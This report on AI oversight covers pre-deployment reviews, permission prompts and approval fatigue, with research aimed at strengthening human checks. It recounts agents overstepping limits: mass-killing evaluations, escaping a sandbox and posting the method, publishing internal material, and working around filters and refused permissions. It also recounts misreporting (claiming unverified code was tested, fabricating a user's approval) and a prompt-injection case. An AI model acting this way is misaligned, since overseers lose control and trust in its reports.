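Giving more reviewers a veto stops more unsafe systems but also more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers would refuse 60% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. If they judge independently, at least one will refuse an unsafe system 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) and a safe one 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). In practice the gain is smaller, because all three may read the same summary and miss the same fault. An extra reviewer therefore helps most if they have seen some of the evidence directly.

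### Recording conditions and changes that void the decision

The decision should specify what the overseer approved, including the system's version, its tools, who may use it, and what monitoring must be running. Without this record, people can easily treat approval for one use as approval for every use.

The record should also specify which changes void the confirmation. Under the strictest rule, any change voids it, but a team that adjusts its software every day would never finish testing. A looser rule covers only changes that matter, so somebody has to judge which ones do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including after deployment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations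 increase the risk. For its most capable models, it also considers at least every six months whether the report needs an update.

A list of visible changes that void the confirmation is easier to apply than a rule based on increased risk, because a team may not know whether a change increased the risk until it has tested the new version. The list would include new weights, a new tool or password, longer sessions, a new group of users, and any change to the monitor. After any of these, the confirmation would be void until the team had repeated the relevant tests. A short set of repeat tests could be enough for minor edits to instructions.

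It is easy to mistake a test of an old version for a test of the new one. The Mythos 5 card describes an agent that presented a code change as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed after the run. The user had to push the agent to test the final code from start to finish. A record of the exact version tested would expose this kind of mistake, because the version in the test log would not match the version awaiting approval.

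Anthropic describes the 24-hour review only for the first deployable version of Mythos Preview. It then adjusted the training several times in response to problems, so the version it shared with outside organisations in April differed from the one that had passed in February. The final version had its own, much longer assessment, but staff had used other versions in between.

### What the Mythos Preview review missed

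Staff began using the model on 24 February. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with versions earlier than the final one. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes.

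In the best-known incident, a simulated user in a test told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way to reach the internet and got the message to the researcher. It then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several obscure but public websites.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review did not reveal the most concerning behaviours, one of which is that many of these behaviours are rare. For example, if a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a team that runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but it will occur about once a day once staff run 10,000 sessions a day.

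The worst behaviours also tended to appear in very long sessions, which the automated audit imitated poorly and which may last longer than a 24-hour window. Because there were few testers, they gave the model fewer kinds of work than it later did inside the company. They were also short of time, so they focused on blatant failures.

There had been hints during training, when the model sometimes exploited loopholes in its tasks. This worried Anthropic somewhat, but it was unclear whether the behavior would carry over to real work. The company admits it did not know the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff, and it believes this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

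Anthropic still thinks the review was worth having, which seems right as long as nobody expects it to catch every problem. The testers looked directly for attempts to steal weights or master keys, which would be too harmful to discover through ordinary use. Monitored use is better at finding rare failures, but it works as a test only if the company can repair the damage. Anthropic considers the risks it ran manageable. The public posts show the limit of testing through monitored use, because nobody can reliably withdraw information once strangers may have read it.

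A longer review would catch more behaviours but would probably still miss very rare ones. In the example above, a week of testing at the same pace would raise the chance of seeing the behaviour from about 10% to about 50%. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, the chance would still be below 1%. More testing before operation therefore can't replace limits on what the model can reach during its first weeks of use.

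OpenAI had a similar experience with its long-running model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations. Both companies learned about the problem from their own staff's use of the models, and could act on it because somebody was reviewing what the models did.

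### The check in later Claude models

It is unclear whether Anthropic repeated the 24-hour review. The system cards for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no section on a check before internal use, though both have sections on how the models behaved while staff were using them. Anthropic may have done the review without reporting it, or it may have relied on its other tests.

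Anthropic made at least one of the planned improvements for Mythos 5, running part of the behavioural audit in real sandboxes and on Anthropic's code. The model seemed to have difficulty distinguishing these tests from real use, which makes the audit more informative. However, the card presents the audit as part of the overall assessment of the model, not as a condition for giving staff access.

Monitoring continued to find problems that a short review would probably miss. Mythos 5 worked around a restriction to complete a task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, though that could still mean almost 100 cases in a million outputs. It also once made up a message from a user approving a change to an experiment, and then made the change. In rare cases, Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 work around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user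 had authorised.

Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. These tests are valuable, but they do not show that anyone checked the model before staff began to use it. A developer that wants others to trust its internal check should report each time whether it took place, even when the answer was "go". Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the check has become routine or the company has dropped it.

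### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI has made the check a regular part of development, with one safety review between research and internal deployment and another before external deployment. In the system it described in November 2026, each review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

During research, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. According to IT之家, staff can later give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring, and watches especially for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

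Reviewers therefore have to ask for new evidence before each new stage. A model may have caused no harm in research only because the sandbox contained it, which is little evidence of what it would do with access to the company's messages. The review before internal deployment is the closest counterpart to Anthropic's 24-hour check, and a fault in the model itself matters much more from that point on.

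OpenAI's description is less specific about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, and the board's safety committee may oversee them, so some models could advance without either body looking at them. The description also covers a general process, so it gives less detail about any single review than Anthropic's account of its 24-hour review.

Google DeepMind's main review depends on a model's capabilities. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards. For advanced abilities in AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. A model below those levels could therefore reach staff without this review, whereas OpenAI's rule applies to every move between stages.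 A capability trigger saves effort on weaker models, but it relies on the company noticing in time that a model has reached a critical level.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for evaluations and conditions for halting deployment or development among the common features of developers' written policies. These commitments specify when a developer should check or stop, but how the developer responds when a model fails is better evidence of whether it would actually stop.

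### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on honesty and on staying within its authorised task. It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work.

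The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. That improvement may be connected to the failure, since a model that persists longer has more chances to go beyond its instructions. OpenAI did not let greater persistence make up for the worse results on honesty and scope. A list of required conditions should work this way, because an average score might have let the model through.

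The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's check is more than a formality. The testers found a problem, and their concerns reached people who could stop the launch, who did so even though the company had a date in mind and its annual developer conference was a day away. If a check has never refused anything, its record alone cannot show whether it is a formality or is working well on models that were safe.

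It is harder to tell how much force the check has. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not identify the two evaluations on which the model had become worse. Without their names and the required scores, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a limit it had set in advance or decided afterwards that the results looked bad. News reports attribute the decision to the company as a whole, so it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it. It is also unclear whether staff continued to use the model.

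OpenAI may also have given up fairly little by refusing. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model, and OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, having paused training on its most capable models only days earlier. A refusal would be stronger evidence if customers badly wanted the model and had no ready substitute.

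A single refusal also doesn't show the check's detection rate, which is the share of unsafe cases it catches. Suppose a company checks 20 models and correctly refuses one. The check caught 100% of the unsafe models if that was the only one, but only 20% if there were five. To tell which is true, the company has to follow up on the models it approved and count the serious failures that appear later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

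## Asking for approval while an agent works

People running a go/no-go check cannot foresee every command an agent will later try to run. Claude Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour review, yet when a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it shut down every similar one at the company. A permission prompt could have shown the researcher the shutdown command before it ran, but this would have helped only if the researcher had read and understood it. Studies from 2026 suggest that people often neither read nor understand such commands.

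### From proposal to action

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the model decides to delete a folder of old build files. It writes a request that names the command-line tool and gives the exact command. The harness (the software around the model) receives the request and holds it.

The harness then compares the request with its rules. Claude Code does this in a fixed order, described in Anthropic's documentation. It starts with any custom checks the developer has added, which can block the request. It then applies rules that forbid certain actions, and then rules that always require a person's approval. After that, it checks the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much the agent may do without asking, and then any rules that allow particular actions in advance. The request goes to a person if a rule requires approval or if none of these steps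 has allowed or blocked it.

The person sees the proposed command and approves or refuses it. If they approve, the harness runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which chooses its next step. If they refuse, the command does not run, and the model may look for another way to finish the task. In a run with nobody at the keyboard, Claude Code by default refuses any request that needs a person's approval. In any interface, an approval must reach the harness through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

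### Approving one action, a session or a plan

In the strictest variant, the agent asks for approval of each action separately. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to switch this off or approve anything in advance. The person always decides on a specific action, but has to do so very often. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on priorities for AI safety research, consider it impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them.

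Some systems let a reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it. Bengio and colleagues mention one, LangChain, which is a toolkit for building agents. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand a step back to a person, who changes its details or adds missing context before it runs. Editing takes longer than clicking "approve", but it requires the reviewer to read the request.

Many agents also let the person approve a type of action for the rest of the session or permanently, much as a phone offers to let an app use the camera once or always. This reduces the number of prompts, but the approval can last longer than the person intended. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not withdraw its access to a folder within a session. A new session started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened. Even a setting that requires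 approval may have exceptions. Claude's chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and later claimed to have inferred permission from the researchers' instructions.

People who approve actions in advance may still be supervising the agent. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to rely less on checking each action beforehand and more on stepping in when something looks wrong. That works when the mistake can be undone, as with a bad edit, but not when the agent has leaked a password.

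Users can also approve a plan before the agent carries it out. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts that plan. The user can edit the plan in a text editor or ask the agent to keep planning. When accepting the plan, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or let an automated check take over.

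A plan shows the purpose of the work and the order of the steps, which a single command rarely does. But it describes actions the agent has not yet worked out in detail. Even if "Remove unused test data" is a sensible step, the command the agent later writes for it may delete the wrong folder. Someone who accepts the plan and hands over to the automated check has approved the approach but none of the commands.

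OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before critical actions and, on sensitive sites such as email, also had a "watch mode" that required active supervision, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's abilities in 2025, has both safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that watch mode pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive. The pause deals with a user who has left, but not with one who is active at the computer without following what the agent is doing.

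Users also cannot easily tell when such protections apply. Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required. OpenAI promises confirmations for "high-impact actions", so it presumably did not count opening a mailbox as one.

### The study with planted commands

Anthropic ran the largest test of permission prompts before deciding to replace them as the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which used 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command,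 and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those (about 5%). So the testers were not simply catching a different kind of danger than auto mode did.

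Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed in other ways, such as by working faster. Approval fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the decline.

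The margin of error with this many testers is only about two percentage points, so chance has little effect on the overall result. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. An engineer who could delete their own company's database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

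The experiment also measured only failures to detect dangerous commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in these sessions, and a check that refused everything would have had a detection rate of 100%. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product against its own standard of danger, in an announcement meant to justify a decision it had already made. It has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption.

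None of this seems enough to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. For plainly dangerous commands, auto mode very probably catches more than a person clicking through prompts. The 13.6% figure should not be used as an estimate for other settings, such as a bank where engineers approve a few changes a day to live systems.

### Approvals in real use

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users approve by reflex, because most requests from a coding agent are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. An approval rate can show whether users are paying attention only if someone knows which requests they should have refused, as in the planted-command study.

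Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a better approach rather than responses to danger, so the figure is not a detection rate. But it does show that users of the same product read proposals and disagree with them when they are asked once per task, in ordinary language, about something they have an opinion on. None of these conditions holds when they are asked to approve a shell command in the middle of a long session.

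Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow certain shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed everything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is equivalent in practice because a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The prompt's detection rate matters little for these users, because a dangerous command may never trigger a prompt.

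Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with and without manual approval. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison includes real consequences, which the experiment could not, but users choose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

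Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode by default, and users who want to approve each action have to choose manual approval. Sessions start with manual approval for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### An independent comparison

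People did much better in an experiment unconnected to any AI company. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who do not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

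Participants who had to approve every action refused the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time and approved the required ones 94.1% of the time. Each decision took roughly eight seconds. Refusal rates varied widely between actions. Of 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Several differences may explain why this result is so much higher than Anthropic's 13.6%. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The session lasted about 11 minutes and had only 18 prompts, far fewer than 50. Participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they were constantly reminded that refusing was sometimes right. The actions were also much milder than a command that wipes a disk, and approving a $12 insurance policy may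 have been a matter of taste. Yan's study shows that a permission prompt can have a detection rate well above 13.6% under favourable conditions, which is consistent with Anthropic's result.

Yan also tested standing rules. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, some 20 percentage points less than those who decided on each action individually. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. About 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead in this group had a person's explicit approval. It is unclear why these participants were more lenient. People who have just written rules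 may feel protected by them, but Yan did not test this.

### Commands that hide their effects

An approval prompt can fail even when the user reads all of it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files on people's computers. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

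In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for both words. One option was to approve the editing command and never be asked about it again, even though that command can rewrite any file. The prompt could have shown this trivial change as one line of text before and after the edit.

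Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues describe a developer whose agent asks to build a project that includes a malicious component. During the build, the component reads the private key that the developer uses to log in to other machines and changes the command-line settings. The prompt shows only the ordinary build command, so even an expert could not detect either action from it.

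These reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people write about accidents and not about approvals that went well. They do show that some failures were not caused by inattention. More training or a reminder to read carefully would not have helped the developer in the build example.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent act first and then showing the user the result. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer. At the end of a session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent, which the agent cannot do itself. Agents that could inspect the changes noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

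This works only for changes that someone can undo. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret key, so YoloFS asks for approval before an agent opens one. The question names the file and the operation, whichever command the agent used. A person can decide in two seconds whether an agent may read their private key, but nobody can safely answer a question like "May the agent build the project?"

### Showing the consequence of an action

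An action that is harmless by itself can also complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks normal.

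Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, based on four principles:

1. Repeat what the user originally wanted. The screen begins with the user's own words, "summary totals only", so that the reviewer does not have to remember them.
2. Show the exact action. The tool, the file and the recipient come from a separate monitor that records what the agent really does, and not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the approval, the software checks again.
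3. State the combined effect. One statement explains that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that sending it would give them to the auditor.
4. Let the reviewer verify each claim. The statement links to the two recorded events behind it, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

The screen does not call the action a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction.

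To test the design, the researchers split 80 volunteers evenly among four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
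| The exact action, the user's instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The detection rate was 45% with the plain prompt and about 76% with the linked account. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, since the full log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points by which unsafe approvals fell.

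It is uncertain whether organising the facts also helps. Reviewers with the linked account approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, while those with the log approved 39 of 120. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked account, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers with the linked account decided about five seconds faster. When violations depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers did equally badly with both screens, approving seven of 30 unsafe requests with each. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

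The linked account improved detection but also raised false refusals, from 8.3% with the plain prompt to 14.2%. That was a good trade-off in the study, where half of the requests were unsafe, but unsafe requests are rare in real work. If 10 out of 10,000 requests were unsafe and the study's rates still applied, the linked account would stop about three more unsafe actions than the plain prompt. It would also lead to nearly 600 more refusals of safe actions and some 47 hours of extra reading. That may be worthwhile for payments or for data that leaves the company, but hardly for every file that an agent edits. The rates would probably change too, since people who almost never see an unsafe request tend to look less closely.

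The linked account also depends on the monitor behind it. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor recognised 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer gets a clear, reassuring but incomplete statement, and may trust it more than a confusing log. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up study to show people deliberately wrong summaries and see who notices. Their volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, so it would also be useful to repeat the experiment with people who review such requests for a living.

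### How developers read prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 developers and other software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they deal with permission prompts. They then surveyed a larger group about the most common answers, and 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, and the planted-command study suggests that the real ones are worse.

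People who skim requests still pay some attention to them. Three quarters of the respondents look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and almost two thirds do so when a request is unexpected. Some look only at the name of the file, others only at the command. This is a sensible way to save effort and would catch many crude mistakes, but it would miss the malicious build and the invoice file, whose name, recipient and tool were all ordinary.

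Developers who were interviewed also gave reasons for approving requests without reading them. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast assistant. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would not read anything and would test the result afterwards. One third of the survey respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a preference and start approving the same kind of action automatically, since the user may only have been tired.

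Prompts often left out what respondents wanted to know. They cared about whether they could undo an action, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it, and ask for additional confirmation when it isn't. The same command may delete a file that can be restored from version control or the only copy of a file, and the harness could often detect which.

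### When a refusal does not settle the matter

A refusal stops one command, but the person may have meant to rule out more. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex while using it in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After a while, the agent stopped asking and kept working. The developer could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

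Agents are built to try something else when a step fails. If a user refuses to let an agent read a password file, the agent may find a solution that needs no password, as the user hoped, or it may look for the password somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should let people choose between refusing only this action and refusing any approach that depends on it.

The software would have to enforce the broader refusal, which is difficult if its rules apply only to particular commands. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the agent could use the command line to get around a restriction on its built-in tools. For instance, an agent that is not allowed to open a file with its file reader can print the contents with a standard shell command. A rule attached to the file itself blocks both routes, so the person only has to refuse once.

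## Deciding which confirmations need a person

Nobody can review every command as carefully as a dangerous one requires, so a team has to choose which actions need a person's approval. The choice depends on how much an approval lowers the risk, which can be calculated from three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all requests that are unsafe. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of unsafe requests that the check refuses, and the false refusal rate, *f*, is the share of safe requests that it refuses.

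Of all requests, a share *p*(1 − *d*) are unsafe and pass the check, while a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) are safe and pass it. Dividing the unsafe requests that pass by all the requests that pass gives the risk that remains after approval:

P(unsafe | approved) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, and the check refuses 3% of the safe ones, so 9,603 safe requests pass. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the rate testers achieved in Anthropic's planted-command study, about 86 unsafe requests also pass. The chance that an approved request is unsafe is then 86 / (86 + 9,603), or about 0.89%. At auto mode's detection rate of 89%, only 11 unsafe requests pass, and the chance is about 0.11%.

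The risk was 1% before any check, so the weaker check removes only about a tenth of it. A check that refuses at random has *d* equal to *f*, so its approvals don't change the risk. An approval is therefore evidence of safety only if the check refuses unsafe requests more often than safe ones.

Refusals are often wrong even when the check is good. In the example, the better check refuses 89 unsafe requests and 297 safe ones, so about three quarters of its refusals are mistakes. So it matters a lot whether a refusal stops work for an hour or only makes the agent try another route.

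### When a check is worth its cost

A check prevents some harm, but it also delays every request and blocks some safe ones. Let *L* be the loss from an unsafe action, *F* the cost of refusing a safe action, and *c* the cost of checking one request. If refusing an unsafe action costs nothing, the check is worth requiring when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

For example, suppose a person takes half a minute to check each request, at a cost of $0.50, and a false refusal costs $5. With the rates above, the person's check pays for itself only if an unsafe action would cost more than about $480. An automated check that costs one cent and catches 89% of unsafe requests pays for itself if an unsafe action would cost more than about $18. If only one request in 10,000 is unsafe, these thresholds rise to about $48,000 and $1,800.

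A person can also check what an automated reviewer has already approved. In the planted-command study, people refused only about 5% of the commands that auto mode had missed. At that rate, the second check is worthwhile only if an unsafe action would cost more than about $11,000. If a rested person with good information caught 60% of those missed commands, the threshold would fall to about $950. A second check is therefore reasonable for a change to a live database but wasteful for an edit to a draft.

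The calculation assumes a fixed detection rate, but the rate tends to fall as the number of requests grows. Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. When it sent only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones went ahead.

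An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious request behind harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but the attack failed when the system sent 26%. These results depend on the fatigue curve Turan assumed, so they don't show how quickly real people tire, but they illustrate why a team should consider how each prompt reduces the reviewer's attention to the next.

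The base rate also depends partly on the reviewer's judgment. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, the cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. A team therefore has to agree on what counts as unsafe before it can estimate *p*.

### Four ways to handle an action

A team has four options for handling an action: forbid it, allow it by a standing rule, send it to an automated reviewer, or send it to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that applies the prohibitions first, then the standing permissions, and leaves the rest to a person. The paper classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. An automated reviewer fits between the standing permissions and the person.

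The table sorts twelve actions of an imaginary company's agent in this way.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Stakes | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the project's files | Nothing to undo | Low | Standing rule |
| Edit a source file under version control | Yes | Low | Standing rule |
| Install a package that the project already lists | Usually | Low | Standing rule |
| Run the project's build script | Depends on the script | Low to high | Automated reviewer |
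| Discard changes that nobody has saved elsewhere | No | Medium | Automated reviewer |
| Stop a job on a shared computer | Yes, but progress may be lost | Medium | Automated reviewer |
| Send a message to a customer | No | Medium | Person |
| Pay a supplier | Rarely | High | Person |
| Change the structure of the live customer database | Only from a good backup | High | Person |
| Give an account full administrator rights | Yes, but not what its owner did with them | High | Person |
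| Send passwords outside the company | No | High | Forbid |
| Switch off the agent's own monitoring | Yes, but not what the agent did meanwhile | High | Forbid |

A standing rule suits actions whose worst outcome is easy to repair. An automated reviewer suits frequent actions whose safety depends on context, since a fixed rule would be wrong too often and a person would tire of checking them. High-stakes actions should go to a person if the agent sometimes has a good reason to take them. If it never does, they should be blocked, because asking a person to confirm them only creates a chance of approval by mistake.

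Companies already divide actions roughly like this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's customers. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these success stories, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence that it works.

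### Permission rules written by users

Standing rules save attention only if they decide some actions without asking the user. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day, users rarely wrote such rules. One group of 34 people decided on every action, a second group of 35 first set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each kind of action, and a third group of 44 used a model that let some actions through and sent them the rest.

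| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Wrote rules in advance | about 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |
| Automated reviewer, then a person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |

In the rule-writing group, "never" rules stopped only 31 of 245 unrequested actions, and people refused another 66 when asked. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked every unrequested action that day without blocking any required one, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. After counting the time spent writing rules, the time saved was small enough to be due to chance.

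Yan also recorded what participants wanted before the day began. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take a particular action but had then set the broader rule to "ask". They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw the context, or a specific, helpful-looking request may be harder to refuse.

When a model passes a doubtful action to a person, the person may approve something the model was right to flag. In the group with the automated reviewer, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had refused those actions itself, none would have gone ahead, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 required actions.

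The participants faced no real consequences, and Yan added some people to the rule-writing group without random assignment. The non-random assignment does not explain the main result, because the gap between writing rules and approving every action was larger, at 25 percentage points, among the randomly assigned participants. The difference between the rule-writing group and the group with the automated reviewer was less certain. Yan suggests offering narrower rules, such as permission to message one particular recipient, and asking the user to confirm them. This seems better than four broad categories, because a single category may cover both a taxi the user needs and a lounge pass they don't.

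### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

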